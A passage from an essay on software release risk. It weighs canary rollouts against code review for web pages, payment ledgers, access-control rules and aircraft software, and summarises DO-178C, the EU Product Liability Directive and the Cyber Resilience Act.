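The calculation treats a slow web page and a leaked medical record as equal harm. A fuller version multiplies the number of people by the harm to each:

expected harm = p × N × [d × c + (1 − d)] × h

Here p is the chance that the change is faulty, N is the number of users, and d is the chance of detecting the fault during the canary. c is the share of users harmed before the rollout stops, and h is the average harm per harmed user that remains after any repair.

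A team can keep the total low without reading the change if a fault would meet four conditions:

- It shows up soon, so that d is close to one.
- It stays within the canary, so that c is as small as the operators planned.
- It does little harm to each person, which keeps h low.
- The team can reverse what harm it does, which lowers h further.

A weakness in one condition can undo the benefit of the others. A 50p error is small and refundable, but a shop with a million orders a day can lose a great deal if nobody notices it.

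| Change | Visible soon? | Small per user? | Reversible? | Confined? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web page layout | Usually | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Payment ledger | Only if someone checks the accounts | Not always | Partly | Not after other systems copy the entries |
| Access-control rule | Rarely | Not always | No | No |
| Aircraft software | Not always | No | No | Not if every aircraft has the fault |

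An online shop can reasonably rely on production to find errors in a new page layout. If the layout hides the payment button, comparing completed orders under the old and new layouts exposes the problem, and switching back restores the button. The shop would still need to check the layout with a screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind customers, because these customers may be too few to affect the average.

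A payment ledger records who has paid and who is owed money. Majors concedes that people don't want financial transactions that complete only "most of the time". A standard check that debits equal credits won't catch an entry that charges the wrong customer the right amount. The shop can reduce this risk by having the new version calculate entries from live orders, without saving them or moving money, and comparing them with the old version's entries. If the two versions are meant to differ, someone has to understand the change well enough to say which differences are right.

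A faulty access-control rule can let a stranger read a customer's orders without raising the error rate. A canary doesn't reliably confine the damage. Suppose the canary is one server in a hundred and requests go to servers at random. An attacker who sends 500 requests has a 99 percent chance of reaching the canary at least once. By sending more requests, the attacker can copy data through it, including data belonging to customers outside the canary.

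Such rules are often short, so reading them closely takes little time. Ordinary review is still poor protection, because reviewers seldom look for security problems. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1 percent of review comments address security, and that historically risky files often get less rigorous review. A team could require a named person to explain each access rule and test it for every kind of user. If the shop has six kinds of user and 20 protected actions, that person would have only 120 combinations to test.

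Aircraft software doesn't meet the most important conditions for relying on production to find errors, because a fault can kill people and a rollback can't undo that. Establishing its reliability would also take billions of failure-free hours, which isn't feasible, so aviation authorities require evidence before the first flight.

### What standards and laws require

US and European aviation authorities accept the 2011 standard DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software is safe enough to certify. It assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have. Level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, has 71 objectives. For 30 of them, someone other than the author has to do the checking.

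Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes code with no stated purpose. Reviews or analyses must confirm that the source code matches its detailed requirements. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program that uses a stored price only when it is both present and recent would need at least three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false in turn.

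DO-178C doesn't forbid generated code, and a tool can take over some of the checking. But if nobody verifies the tool's output, the developer has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use. The standard also allows developers to use a product's service history as evidence, though they can't build that history by carrying passengers on unchecked flight software. They have to show that the software was under version control, that its past use resembles the planned use, and that operators reliably reported problems.

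The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they were not negligent. Liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, so injured people don't have to show that the manufacturer should have read the code, and having read it doesn't exempt the manufacturer.

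The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and destroyed or corrupted data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Delta's position. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or privacy violations by themselves, so an overcharged customer or someone whose address leaked would probably have to use another law, if one applies.

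Under the directive, a manufacturer can't avoid liability by saying that the product was safe when sold if the defect came from a later update under its control. If it fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. Manufacturers can generally defend themselves by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. Because the test is what anyone could have discovered, it would not be enough for a manufacturer to show that none of its staff had read the code.

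The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements that apply before anyone suffers damage. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, with exceptions such as certified aviation products. It would probably cover the shop's phone app, but generally not a website on its own. From 11 December 2027, when most of the act's duties start, manufacturers will have to assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, list each product's main software components, and regularly test and review its security. The act doesn't require a person to read every line of code. Manufacturers will also have to handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years.

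The act's reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A team that has never read the affected code may have only those three days to work out what the vulnerability is and what users can do about it. Once the act's main duties apply, manufacturers will also have to distribute security updates "without delay". A manufacturer that staged a security fix over a week might have to explain why it left some customers exposed for that long.
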